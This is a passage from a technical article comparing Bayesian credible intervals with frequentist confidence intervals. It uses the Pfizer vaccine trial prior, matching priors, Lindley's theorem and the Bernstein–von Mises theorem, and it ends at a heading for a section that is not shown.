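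The prior affects the error rate too. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* gives the example of a 150-patient safety trial that requires a posterior probability of 97.5%. Its type I error rate is 2.3% with a flat prior, close to the 2.4% of an ordinary frequentist test. With a prior that favours the new device, it rises to 4.5%.

Some Bayesians would see no need for this adjustment. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) uses this trial as an example and notes that a Bayesian can draw conclusions from the one trial that took place, without averaging over repetitions that never happen, as a type I error rate does. Regulators generally want to see the error rate, so the vaccine's sponsors needed an analysis that both sides could accept. The choice of threshold turned out not to matter, because the researchers looked at the data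 only twice and the final posterior probability of an efficacy above 30% was more than 99.99%.

### Did anyone believe the prior?

In a 2021 blog post, the statistician Stephen Senn argued that the prior "clearly does not reflect what anybody believed" about the vaccine before the trial. He suspected that the statisticians had started from the flat Beta(1, 1), whose mean corresponds to an efficacy of zero, and then changed its first number to move the mean to 30%. That would have meant solving *a*/(*a* + 1) = 0.4118, which gives 0.700102. Gasparini thinks the six digits, which make the prior look very precise, are probably the result of a rounding error. The exact mean, 0.7/1.7, gives *a* = 0.7.

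Senn also objected that the prior did not need to be centred on 30%. A Bayesian can start from any prior and calculate the probability that the efficacy is above 30%. The prior's mean θ corresponds to an efficacy of 30%, but its median corresponds to 41%, so it is not really centred on 30%.

The prior's other implications support his main point. The prior gives a probability of about 25% that the vaccine at least doubles the rate of Covid-19, and only 19% that its efficacy is above 90%. It is hard to imagine a company running a trial with more than 40,000 people if its scientists believed that.

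Gasparini agrees that Pfizer's researchers expected much more than 30%. He defends the prior as deliberately pessimistic, meant to convince sceptics and to protect the company from the charge of biasing the analysis in its favour. For this reason, some Bayesians recommend designing a trial with a prior that expresses the researchers' real beliefs and analysing it with a more neutral one.

This is a reasonable defence of the analysis. But if nobody held the prior, the 95% attached to the interval is the credence someone would have if they had started with that prior and then seen the data, not anyone's actual degree of belief.

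The data were strong enough that many other starting assumptions give nearly the same interval. Ji and Yuan tried a prior that adds nothing to either count, and got an interval of 90.9% to 97.9%. They also tried modelling the risk of infection separately in each group, and got lower limits between 90.6% and 90.9%. These differences are small, but some of them are larger than the change in the lower limit from switching to the confidence interval. A strong prior, for example one with the same mean but the weight of 100 cases, would have lowered the estimated efficacy substantially, to about 78%.

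Senn accepted that the prior hardly affected the result, and he thought good design and conduct mattered more here than the choice of framework. He asked what the Bayesian element had added to the analysis, though he admitted that a Bayesian could ask what removing it would gain.

Ji and Yuan argue that a Bayesian analysis lets researchers address the clinical question directly. They calculate a 98% probability that the vaccine's efficacy is above 90%, and they think this would help decision-makers more than a p-value or a confidence interval. They complain that the published article made too little of such probabilities. It gave the probability of an efficacy above 30% in a table, but didn't mention it in the text until the discussion. They also want researchers to report the full posterior distribution and the prior, so that readers can see what the probabilities depend on.

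The 98% probability that the efficacy is above 90% depends slightly on the prior. With a prior that adds nothing to the counts, it would be about 99%. A frequentist can get a number close to the remaining 2% without any prior. If the efficacy were exactly 90%, the chance of seeing 8 or fewer vaccine cases among the 170 would be about 2.5%. This is a p-value, not the probability that the efficacy is below 90%.

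## When are the two answers exactly equal, and why?

The two vaccine intervals were close but not equal. In some problems the confidence and credible intervals are exactly equal, and the simplest is estimating an average from a few measurements with a known spread. The woman whose blood pressure measured 145 and then 135 had a 95% confidence interval of 131.7 to 148.3, while her doctor's prior gave a slightly lower credible interval. If the doctor instead uses a flat prior, with equal density at every blood pressure, the credible interval exactly equals the confidence interval.

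### A normal mean with a flat prior

Let θ be the woman's usual blood pressure. Her readings vary around θ in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 6, so the average of two readings, x̄, varies around θ with a standard deviation of s = 6/√2 = 4.24.

A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. So, whatever θ is,

P(θ − 1.96s ≤ x̄ ≤ θ + 1.96s | θ) = 0.95

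The average is within 1.96s of θ exactly when θ is within 1.96s of the average. The interval x̄ ± 1.96s therefore has 95% coverage, and here it is 140 ± 8.3.

The Bayesian starts from the likelihood. The two readings together have a likelihood proportional to

exp(−[(145 − θ)² + (135 − θ)²] / 72)

The expression in square brackets equals 2(140 − θ)² + 50. The 50 only multiplies the likelihood by a constant, so the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(140 − θ)²/36). A flat prior multiplies this by another constant. The result has the shape of a normal distribution for θ, centred at 140 with a standard deviation of 4.24, and 95% of it lies between 131.7 and 148.3.

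One-sided p-values match posterior probabilities too. Suppose the null hypothesis is that θ is at most 130. The p-value is the probability of an average of 140 or more if θ is exactly 130, the value in the null hypothesis that makes such an average most likely. An average of 140 is 2.36 standard deviations above 130, so the p-value is 0.0092. The posterior probability that θ is at most 130 is the area under the posterior curve more than 2.36 standard deviations below 140, which is also 0.0092. If the null hypothesis is that θ is at most 135, both numbers are 0.12.

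A flat prior on an unbounded range is not a real probability distribution, because its total is infinite. Bayes' theorem still gives a posterior here because the likelihood falls quickly on both sides of 140. One can also approach the flat prior through ordinary ones. Raising the standard deviation of the doctor's original prior from 12 to 60 gives an interval of 131.6 to 148.2, and raising it to 600 gives 131.7 to 148.3. The match gets as close as one likes but is never quite exact. (Whether anyone could believe a prior that treats a blood pressure of a million as no less plausible than 120 is a separate question.)

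### Why the tail areas match

In this example, the density of the data depends only on the data minus the parameter. Statisticians call such a parameter a location parameter, because changing it slides the whole distribution along without altering its shape. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, shows that the two tail areas are then equal for any shape of distribution. If f is the density of the error, x is the observed value and the prior is flat,

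P(data ≤ x | θ) = ∫ f(y − θ) dy, for y from −∞ to x
= ∫ f(z) dz, for z from −∞ to x − θ
= ∫ f(x − t) dt, for t from θ to ∞
= P(parameter ≥ θ | x)

The first integral runs over possible data with the parameter fixed, and the third runs over possible parameters with the data fixed. Both add up the probability of the same errors. For example, if θ is 130, an average of 140 or more requires an error of at least +10. If the average is 140, a θ of 130 or less requires the same. The p-value and the posterior probability are therefore both the probability of an error of at least +10.

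The distribution doesn't have to be symmetric. Fraser also uses the extreme value distribution, which engineers fit to data such as the highest flood of each year. In its standard form, large positive errors are more likely than large negative ones. If the observed value is 10, both methods therefore give a 95% interval that extends further below the observation than above it, from 6.3 to 11.3.

We can also explain the match by looking at what the doctor learns about the error from the data. With her original prior, an average of 140 is higher than she expected, so she suspects that the readings were too high, by about 2.2 on average. With a flat prior, she expects no value more than any other, so no average gives her reason to suspect an error in either direction. After she sees the data, her beliefs about the error remain a normal distribution around zero, which is the distribution the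 frequentist uses. *On the behavior of Bayesian credible intervals* states the condition formally: under a flat prior, the data minus the parameter has the same distribution given the parameter as given the data.

This also explains why equal numbers of wells at each nitrate level did not make every posterior probability exactly 80% in the earlier example. The levels stopped at 1 and 3, so a yellow strip could not come from a well of level 0, and its colour still gave some information about the error.

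### Lifetimes and the t-interval

Some errors multiply the parameter instead of adding to it. Suppose that light bulbs have an average life of θ hours and that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, so that

P(lifetime ≤ t | θ) = 1 − e^(−t/θ)

One bulb lasts 1,000 hours. If the average life θ were 39,500 hours, a bulb would have only a 2.5% chance of failing that early. If θ were 271 hours, a bulb would have only a 2.5% chance of lasting that long. The 95% confidence interval for θ is therefore 271 to 39,500 hours, which is wide because it comes from a single bulb.

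Here θ is a scale parameter because changing it stretches the distribution. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so log θ is a location parameter and needs a flat prior. The corresponding prior density for θ is proportional to 1/θ, which gives the range from 10 to 100 hours the same weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. With this prior, the posterior probability that the average life is at least θ is 1 − e^(−1,000/θ). This is the same as the frequentist formula, so the 95% credible interval is also 271 to 39,500 hours. Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2015), in *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling*, derive the same match for samples of any size and for the wider gamma family of distributions.

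A prior that is flat in θ itself gives no credible interval after one bulb, because the resulting posterior has an infinite total. As with the factory's cubes, "flat" means something different on each scale, and the two answers match only when the prior is flat on one particular scale.

Researchers seldom know the spread of their measurements. The standard frequentist answer is the t-interval, which estimates the standard deviation σ from the data and widens the interval to allow for the extra uncertainty. *Objective Priors* (2011) shows that a prior flat in the mean and proportional to 1/σ gives exactly the same interval. For the readings of 145 and 135, it runs from 76.5 to 203.5, which is wide because two readings give very little information about their spread.

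The exact power of σ in the prior matters. A prior proportional to 1/σ² looks just as reasonable, but its 95% credible interval for these readings runs from 124.8 to 155.2. If researchers used that prior on many pairs of readings, only about 80% of their "95%" intervals would contain the true mean.

### The general result

Shifts and stretches form a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. When the data result from combining the parameter with an error of known distribution, by adding, multiplying or both, the prior that gives an exact match is the *right Haar prior*. This prior does not change if every possible parameter value is combined with the same fixed error. For example, adding 10 to every value leaves a flat prior flat, and doubling every value leaves 1/θ unchanged.

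| How the error acts | Right Haar prior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the parameter | flat | normal mean with known spread |
| Multiplies the parameter | 1/θ | average life of a bulb |
| Is stretched by σ, then added to the mean | 1/σ | t-interval |

Taraldsen and Lindqvist's proof generalizes the argument about the doctor. If combining the prior with any error leaves the prior unchanged, then every error leads to the same predictions about the data. The data therefore provide no information about which error occurred, and the Bayesian keeps the frequentist's starting error distribution. The order of stretching and shifting matters, and the prior 1/σ² fails because it is unchanged only when they are combined in the opposite order to the one the proof requires.

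The match covers more than one-sided limits. According to *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025), when a model has this structure, the credible sets made up of the parameter values with the highest posterior density are also confidence sets.

Exact matching doesn't always pick out a single prior. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) discusses models that fit more than one group, such as the normal distribution for several related measurements. Each group has its own right Haar prior, and different priors can give different posteriors from the same data. Some critics see this as an argument against objective Bayesian methods, since a Bayesian cannot use matching coverage to choose among these priors.

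### Counting events

Counts come in whole numbers, so they cannot slide smoothly along with a parameter. Some limits still match exactly.

Suppose physicists watch for a rare decay, with no background events that could be mistaken for it, and see no decays. If decays happen independently and the expected number is μ, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ). The frequentist 90% upper limit is the value of μ at which that probability is 10%. Solving e^(−μ) = 0.1 gives 2.30. A Bayesian with a flat prior on μ from zero upwards has a posterior density of e^(−μ), which leaves 10% of the probability above 2.30, so her 90% upper limit is the same.

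But the limits can now match even when the probabilities differ. The posterior probability that μ is below 2.30 is exactly 90%. The coverage of the frequentist procedure is at least 90% and depends on μ. If μ is 2, the coverage is 100%, because even a count of zero gives a limit of 2.30.

The upper limits also match for any larger count n. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) gives the identity behind this:

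P(at most n events | μ) = ∫ tⁿe^(−t)/n! dt, for t from μ to ∞

The left-hand side is the frequentist's tail probability, and the right-hand side is the posterior probability, under a flat prior, that the mean is greater than μ. *Neutrino emission upper limits with maximum likelihood estimators* (2020) points out that the equality is not trivial, because a Poisson mean is not a location parameter.

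Waiting times help explain the identity. If events arrive at an average rate of one per hour, μ is the length of the experiment in hours. At most three events arrive by time μ if and only if the fourth arrives after μ. The waiting time for the fourth event has the density t³e^(−t)/3!, which is also the posterior density for μ after three events if the prior is flat.

The lower limit uses the opposite tail, the probability of at least three events. At least three events arrive by time μ exactly when the *third* arrives by time μ. The waiting time for the third event has the density t²e^(−t)/2!, which is the posterior under a prior of 1/μ. So the two ends of the frequentist interval correspond to different priors.

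Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, compares 68% intervals for a count of three.

| Method | Prior | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | none | 1.37 | 5.92 |
| Bayesian | flat | 2.09 | 5.92 |
| Bayesian | 1/μ | 1.37 | 4.64 |
| Bayesian | 1/√μ | 1.72 | 5.27 |

Only the frequentist interval guarantees its coverage. The prior 1/√μ is a compromise that matches neither limit. According to Cousins, particle physicists nearly always use the flat prior because they usually want upper limits. They use Bayesian calculations mainly to get frequentist results, and many statisticians would choose a different prior. *Estimation of Upper Limits Using a Poisson Statistic* notes that the prior 1/μ gives them no upper limit when they count zero events, because it puts infinite weight near μ = 0.

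### Why the vaccine intervals were not identical

The Clopper–Pearson interval from the vaccine trial has the same split. For x cases in the vaccine group out of n in total, the limits of the 95% interval for the vaccine group's share θ are

lower limit = 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
upper limit = 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) shows that the two limits are posterior percentiles under different priors. The lower limit comes from a Beta(0, 1) prior, which acts like one extra placebo case, and the upper limit comes from a Beta(1, 0) prior, which acts like one extra vaccine case. Neither prior integrates to a finite total. No single prior chosen before the trial could produce both limits for every possible result and confidence level.

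This explains why the published credible interval for the vaccine's efficacy fits inside the confidence interval. Adding vaccine cases moves the posterior for θ up, and adding placebo cases moves it down. Any prior that adds between zero and one case to each group therefore gives a posterior between the two that define the Clopper–Pearson limits, so its equal-tailed credible interval stays within those limits. The trial's prior, which adds 0.7 vaccine cases and 1 placebo case, and a flat prior, which adds one of each, are both in this range.

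The extra case matters most when there are very few or no cases. If none of 100 patients has a side effect, a formula in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk of 0 to 3.6%. The Beta(1, 0) prior gives the same upper limit, but the Beta(0, 1) prior gives no usable posterior.

### Fisher's fiducial argument

The standard frequentist interval for a Poisson mean is named after Garwood. According to Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, Garwood derived it using Ronald Fisher's *fiducial* argument, not a Bayesian method or Neyman's. Fisher introduced the fiducial argument in 1930 to get a probability distribution for a parameter without using a prior.

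Before anyone takes the blood pressure readings, the error x̄ − θ has a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 4.24, whatever θ is. After seeing an average of 140, Fisher would still give the error this distribution. Since θ is 140 minus the error, θ must have a normal distribution around 140. This is the same as the posterior from a flat prior, though Fisher never mentioned one. More generally, if F(x | θ) is the probability of data no greater than x, and F falls as θ rises, the fiducial density of θ is −∂F/∂θ.

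Neyman would have accepted the limits but not a distribution for θ, whereas Fisher accepted both. *Fiducial theory and optimal inference* (2013) cites his later view that a fiducial distribution represents the state of knowledge about the parameter, just as a posterior does. The American statistician Leonard Savage called the fiducial argument an attempt to make the Bayesian omelette without breaking the Bayesian eggs, meaning that it sought a posterior without using a prior.

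The doubtful step is keeping the same distribution for the error after seeing the data. *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) objects that this step must use some information beyond the data and the model, so the argument is not free of a prior. The doctor's case supports this objection. With her original prior, she had good reason to think the readings were too high. She would keep the same distribution for the error only if she had no such information, and a flat prior is one way of stating that assumption.

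### Lindley's theorem

In 1958, Dennis Lindley worked out when a fiducial distribution is also a Bayesian posterior. For one parameter and one continuous observation, the two match if and only if the data and the parameter can be transformed so that the parameter becomes a location parameter. The prior must then be flat on the parameter's new scale.

The proof starts by setting the two densities equal. If h(θ) is the prior density and g(x) is the overall density of the data,

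−∂F/∂θ = h(θ) × (∂F/∂x) / g(x)

The left-hand side is the fiducial density. On the right, ∂F/∂x is the likelihood, so the whole expression is Bayes' theorem. Every solution of this equation has the form

F(x | θ) = S(G(x) − H(θ))

where S is some function, and G and H are the integrals of g and h. The data and the parameter now enter only through a difference, which is what defines a location parameter. For the light bulb, G and H are both logarithms. Taraldsen and Lindqvist point out that H(θ) must have a flat prior over the whole number line, so the prior for θ always has an infinite total. In problems of this kind, no ordinary prior can give an exact match at every confidence level.

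Fisher's first example does not meet Lindley's condition. In 1930 Fisher derived a fiducial distribution for the correlation between two normally distributed measurements, using only the sample correlation. No prior on the correlation alone gives this distribution as its posterior, but a right Haar prior on all five parameters of the full problem (two means, two standard deviations and the correlation) does. So Lindley's condition for a single parameter does not carry over directly to larger problems.

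Lindley also showed that, outside location problems, the fiducial argument can give inconsistent results when data arrive in stages. *Safe Probability* (2016) explains that the prior implied by the fiducial distribution changes with the sample size in such cases. Suppose one researcher calculates a fiducial distribution from ten observations and updates it on ten more by Bayes' theorem, while another calculates it directly from all twenty. They can get different answers from the same data.

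Lindley took his theorem as evidence against Fisher's approach, and by extension against treating confidence as probability. Fraser argues that it counts equally against the Bayesian side, because outside location problems a posterior lacks the long-run guarantee that confidence limits have. He describes Bayesian posteriors from default priors as "quick and dirty confidence", meaning a convenient approximation that can go badly wrong.

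Lindley cared most about consistent updating, and Fraser cares most about how often statements turn out to be true. The theorem isn't evidence for either view over the other. A researcher can have both properties exactly in location problems, but has to give up one in other smooth one-parameter problems, though the sacrifice is often small with plenty of data.

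## Why do the two answers converge as data accumulate?

With enough data, almost any reasonable prior gives nearly the same interval as a frequentist method. Exact agreement requires a special kind of problem and a special prior.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 60% of its tosses, and two Bayesians want to estimate θ, its probability of heads. One has a flat prior. The other expects the coin to be roughly fair and uses a Beta(20, 20) prior, which has the weight of about 40 earlier tosses split evenly between heads and tails. The table compares their 95% credible intervals with a 95% Wilson confidence interval. The Wilson interval contains every θ within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share of heads, where the standard deviation is calculated from that θ.

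| Heads / tosses | Flat prior | Fair-coin prior | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 10 | 30.8% to 83.3% | 38.3% to 65.6% | 31.3% to 83.2% |
| 60 / 100 | 50.2% to 69.1% | 48.9% to 65.2% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| 600 / 1,000 | 56.9% to 63.0% | 56.6% to 62.6% | 56.9% to 63.0% |

After ten tosses, the second Bayesian's interval is about half as wide as the others. After 1,000, the intervals' corresponding limits differ by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The intervals also narrow, so it is fairer to measure the gap between the answers relative to interval width. The distance between the two posterior means is 14% of the flat-prior interval's width after 100 tosses, 6% after 1,000, and would be 2% after 10,000.

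The second Bayesian's prior density is 2.2 times as high at 50% as at 60%, and that ratio doesn't change as the coin is tossed. The likelihood is 1.2 times as high at 60% as at 50% after ten tosses, 7.5 times as high after 100, and more than 500 million times as high after 1,000.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) traces it to Laplace in 1820. Sergei Bernstein proved a version in 1917, and Richard von Mises, a frequentist, proved another in 1931. Lucien Le Cam used their names for it in 1953 and proved a more general version.

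Let θ₀ be the true parameter and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. For the coin, θ̂ is the share of heads. The Fisher information I(θ) measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values:

I(θ) = −E[∂² log P(x | θ) / ∂θ²]

For a coin this is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The theorem is that, as the number of observations n grows,

max over sets A of |P(θ in A | data) − N(A)| → 0

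where N is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(n I(θ₀)), and the convergence is in probability. The prior does not appear in this limit. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, using θ̂ in place of θ₀ gives a standard deviation of 1.55 percentage points and a 95% interval of 57.0% to 63.0%.

The standard version has these conditions:

- The model is correct, and the observations are independent draws from it.
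- The number of parameters stays fixed as n grows.
- θ₀ is inside the range of possible values, not at its edge.
- The log-likelihood is smooth near θ₀, the Fisher information there is positive, and enough data would distinguish θ₀ from every other value.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀.

The last condition is mild, but someone who gives zero probability to every θ between 55% and 65% will never conclude that θ is 60%. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, relaxes some of the other conditions by dropping the technical smoothness assumptions for models in which the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave (they never curve upwards).

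The proof starts by expanding the log-likelihood around its peak. The slope there is zero, so

log-likelihood(θ) ≈ log-likelihood(θ̂) − ½ n I(θ̂)(θ − θ̂)²

The next term has the size of n(θ − θ̂)³. When θ is within a few multiples of 1/√n of the peak, the squared term stays about the same size as n grows, but the cubed term shrinks like n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n. The prior hardly changes over such a short distance, so it acts like a flat prior. Values of θ much farther away have likelihoods that shrink exponentially with n, and a fixed prior cannot make up for that. This leaves the exponential of a downward parabola, which is a normal curve.

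The frequentist half of the argument uses the central limit theorem. In repeated experiments, θ̂ is nearly normally distributed around θ₀, also with variance 1/(n I(θ₀)). A large sample therefore turns almost any smooth problem into the blood pressure problem, which has a normal error of known spread and a flat prior, and where the two intervals are equal.

This gives the right coverage to intervals that run between fixed percentiles of the posterior, but not to every set with a 95% posterior probability. Suppose a Bayesian takes her central 95% interval for the coin and removes the single value 50%. The set still has a posterior probability of 95%, because a single point has zero probability. But if the coin is exactly fair, the set never contains the true value, so its coverage is zero.

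### How fast does the gap close?

The doctor's blood pressure example shows how the error shrinks. Her original prior has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 12, but suppose the woman's usual blood pressure is really 140. Single readings still vary with a standard deviation of 6. The table shows how often the doctor's posterior limits would be right in repeated use.

| Readings | True value below her 95% upper limit | True value above her 95% lower limit | True value between the two |
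|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.1% | 96.6% | 89.70% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 95.8% | 89.92% |
| 400 | 94.6% | 95.4% | 89.98% |

Her prior pulls both limits down, so the upper limit falls below the true value slightly too often, and the lower limit falls above it slightly too rarely. Taking four times as many readings halves these errors, so they are of order 1/√n, where n is the number of readings. They nearly cancel in the two-sided interval, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. The remaining error is of order 1/n, so four times as many readings cut it to a quarter. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), John Hartigan proved in 1966 that standard credible intervals have coverage errors smaller than some constant divided by n.

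A *matching prior* is one whose credible intervals have, exactly or nearly, the same coverage as their posterior probability. Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, looked for a prior that would make one-sided limits more accurate. For smooth models with one parameter and continuous data, they found that only one prior reduces the error from order 1/√n to order 1/n in general:

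prior density ∝ √I(θ)

This is Jeffreys' prior. Harold Jeffreys had a different reason for proposing it in the 1940s. His rule gives equivalent priors whichever scale a researcher uses for the parameter.

Malay Ghosh explains the match in a comment on *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, by Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001). The spread of θ̂ usually depends on θ, but stretching the scale by the right amount at each point makes the spread constant. The problem is then approximately a location problem, so the prior should be flat on the new scale. Converting that flat prior back to the original scale gives √I(θ).

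For the coin, the new scale is the arcsine of √θ, and Jeffreys' prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2). For a Poisson mean, Jeffreys' prior is 1/√μ, which is the compromise prior in the physicists' table. The priors that gave exact matches for a normal mean and for the life of a light bulb are also Jeffreys' priors.

Problems with several parameters are harder. For a mean and a standard deviation together, Jeffreys' rule gives 1/σ², the prior whose "95%" intervals contained the true mean for only about 80% of pairs of readings. According to *Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic* (2015), Peers extended the 1963 work to such models in 1965.

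The prior then depends on which parameter the researcher wants to estimate. Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, point out that this is far from ordinary Bayesian practice, which usually uses one prior for every question about a model. They study estimates for many small areas, such as average incomes in small towns, where statisticians improve each area's estimate by using data from the others. They start with intervals that have good frequentist coverage, then find a prior under which the same intervals have, on average, nearly the right posterior probability.

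Matching priors must be chosen separately for prediction. *The predictive discrepancy* (2026) considers intervals for the next observation, which have a coverage error of order 1/n. A prior that removes this error for 95% intervals may not do so for 90% intervals. If no prior removes the error at every level, a researcher can still compare priors by the size of their error.

### Coverage for a proportion

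Many textbooks apply the normal approximation directly to proportions and give the interval

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n)

This is called the Wald interval. Its coverage approaches 95% as tosses accumulate for any fixed θ between 0 and 1, but Brown and colleagues show that it does so erratically. With 100 tosses, the coverage is 95.2% if θ is 0.106 and 91.1% if θ is 0.107. If θ is 0.005, the coverage is 94.5% with 591 tosses and 79.2% with 592. The extra toss moves the upper limit for a single head just below 0.005, so the interval misses θ when exactly one head comes up, which happens about 15% of the time.

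Other intervals with the same limit do much better. For ten tosses, one can add up the probabilities of the results whose intervals contain the true θ. The table gives this total for the Wilson interval, the credible interval from Jeffreys' prior and the Clopper–Pearson interval used in the vaccine trial.

| True θ | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
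| 0.2 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 0.4 | 98.2% | 94.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals is above 95% for some values of θ and below it for others. The averaging rule from the wells example explains this for the Jeffreys interval, because its posterior probability is 95% for every result and so its coverage must average 95% when weighted by Jeffreys' prior. Brown and colleagues extend the interval to 0 when there are no heads and to 1 when there are no tails, which raises the average slightly. They found that this version's average coverage was very close to 95% even with equal weight on every θ and few tosses.

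Both intervals can have low coverage when the probability of heads is near 0 or 1. In large samples, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to about 92% when the expected number of heads is at least one, and to 84% when the expected number is about 0.18. Brown and colleagues remove the worst drops in coverage by changing a few of the intervals' limits. They recommend either interval for up to 40 tosses.

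The Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least 95% coverage, but Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". The Jeffreys interval always lies inside it, as the vaccine trial's credible interval did.

Some of the statisticians who commented on the article disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that it is better for an interval to contain the true value more often than stated than less often. They recommended newer intervals that also guarantee 95% coverage but are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. With 25 tosses, these were on average at most 0.025 wider than the Jeffreys interval.

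Their objection is a good one if 95% is meant as a guarantee, as Neyman meant it. Intervals from Jeffreys' prior contain the true value about 95% of the time on average across the range of θ, but for a particular coin the rate can be lower.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose the blood pressure readings have a standard deviation of 12, but everyone believes it is 6. A Bayesian with a flat prior and a frequentist both report the same interval, the average ± 1.96 × 6/√n. This interval is half as wide as it should be, so it contains the true value only 67% of the time, regardless of the number of readings.

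Kleijn and van der Vaart use a similar example to show that credible intervals from a wrong model can have far too much or too little coverage. In large samples, if the posterior's standard deviation is k times the real standard deviation of the estimate, a 95% credible interval has a coverage of

2Φ(1.96k) − 1

where Φ is the probability below a given value in a standard normal distribution. *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (2026) derives a formula of this form and proposes a method whose large-sample coverage is at least the stated level.

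Frequentists have a standard way to correct the width of an interval when the model is wrong. Let D be the average curvature of the log-likelihood for one observation, and V the variance of its slope, both at the parameter value that fits the true distribution best. The posterior variance is about 1/(nD), but the estimate's variance is V/(nD²), called the sandwich variance. If the model is correct, V equals D and the two variances are the same. If it is wrong, a frequentist can estimate V and D from the data and widen or narrow the interval to match the sandwich variance.

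Bayesians can get the same effect by raising the likelihood to a power before using Bayes' theorem. For the blood pressure readings, the right power is 1/4, so each counts as a quarter of a reading. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) shows how to choose the power from the data so that coverage approaches the stated level. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews several other repairs. These methods all give up the ordinary Bayesian posterior to get better coverage. Neither they nor the sandwich variance can help if the best-fitting value in a wrong model is not the quantity the researcher wanted.

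### At the edge of the range

Suppose an effect cannot be negative and its true value is exactly zero. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the non-negative values calculates a central 95% credible interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. The lower limit is therefore always above zero, and the interval never contains the true value. More data shorten the interval, but its coverage remains zero. If she reports only an upper limit, the range from zero to that limit always contains the true value, so its coverage is 100%.

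Bochkina mentions special versions of the theorem for parameters on a boundary, where the posterior is not approximately normal. If the true effect is slightly above zero, the ordinary theorem applies, but its normal approximation is good only once the sample is large enough to separate the effect clearly from zero.

### When parameters multiply with the data

In 1948, Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described problems in which every new group of observations adds an unknown parameter. Suppose a clinic takes two blood pressure readings from each of m people to estimate the variance of readings around a person's usual blood pressure, and the true variance is 36. Each person adds two readings and one parameter, her usual blood pressure.

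The maximum likelihood estimate uses the deviations of each person's two readings from their average. Because that average always lies midway between the two readings, the deviations are too small, and the estimate settles on 18 even as the clinic measures more people. A frequentist can correct this by dividing the sum of the squared deviations by m, the number of people, instead of by 2m, the number of readings.

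In this example, a Bayesian's answer depends on the prior even with unlimited data. If she uses a flat prior for each person's blood pressure and 1/σ for the standard deviation, the posterior for the variance converges to 36. If she applies Jeffreys' rule to all the parameters together, the prior for m people is 1/σ^(m+1), and the posterior converges to 18. The usual argument for convergence assumes that the prior stays fixed while the data accumulate, but the Jeffreys prior gains another factor of 1/σ with every person, so the data never outweigh it.

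Some models have infinitely many parameters. For example, a researcher can describe an unknown curve as an infinite sum of finer and finer waves, with the height of each wave as a parameter. Dennis Cox showed in 1993 that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem can fail for such models, and Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, gave simpler examples.

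In Freedman's main example, the data measure every height with an error variance of 1/n, and the prior for the *i*th height is normal around zero with a variance of 1/*i*². The posterior mean for that height is the measured value multiplied by

n / (n + *i*²)

With n = 100, the data get 99% of the weight for the first height, 50% for the tenth and 10% for the thirtieth. With n = 10,000, they get 50% for the hundredth. However large n is, the prior still gets more weight than the data for infinitely many heights.

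The theorem still works for any fixed, finite set of heights, and the estimated curve as a whole approaches the true one. But suppose the Bayesian reports all the curves within a certain total squared distance of her estimate, with the distance chosen to give this region 95% posterior probability. Freedman's results imply that, for almost any true curve drawn from her own prior, the region's coverage does not converge as n grows. It comes arbitrarily close to 0% at some sample sizes and to 100% at others. The averaging rule still holds, but only across all the curves that her prior allows.

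Freedman notes that most of these difficulties already appear with about √n parameters, or 100 parameters for 10,000 observations. He concludes that the data swamp the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters.

Later work found agreement in some of these larger models. A researcher may want only one number from a model that also contains an unknown curve, such as a drug's effect when the outcome also depends on age in an unknown way. Bickel and Kleijn (2012), in *The semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, give conditions under which the posterior for that number is still approximately normal with the right spread. In their examples, the hardest condition to meet is that this posterior narrows at the usual rate of 1/√n.

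*Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) proves that certain one-sided credible intervals for species missing from a sample have valid coverage in the limit. This holds for a broad range of prior settings, although they still affect coverage in finite samples.

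## Is a p-value ever the probability that a hypothesis is true?

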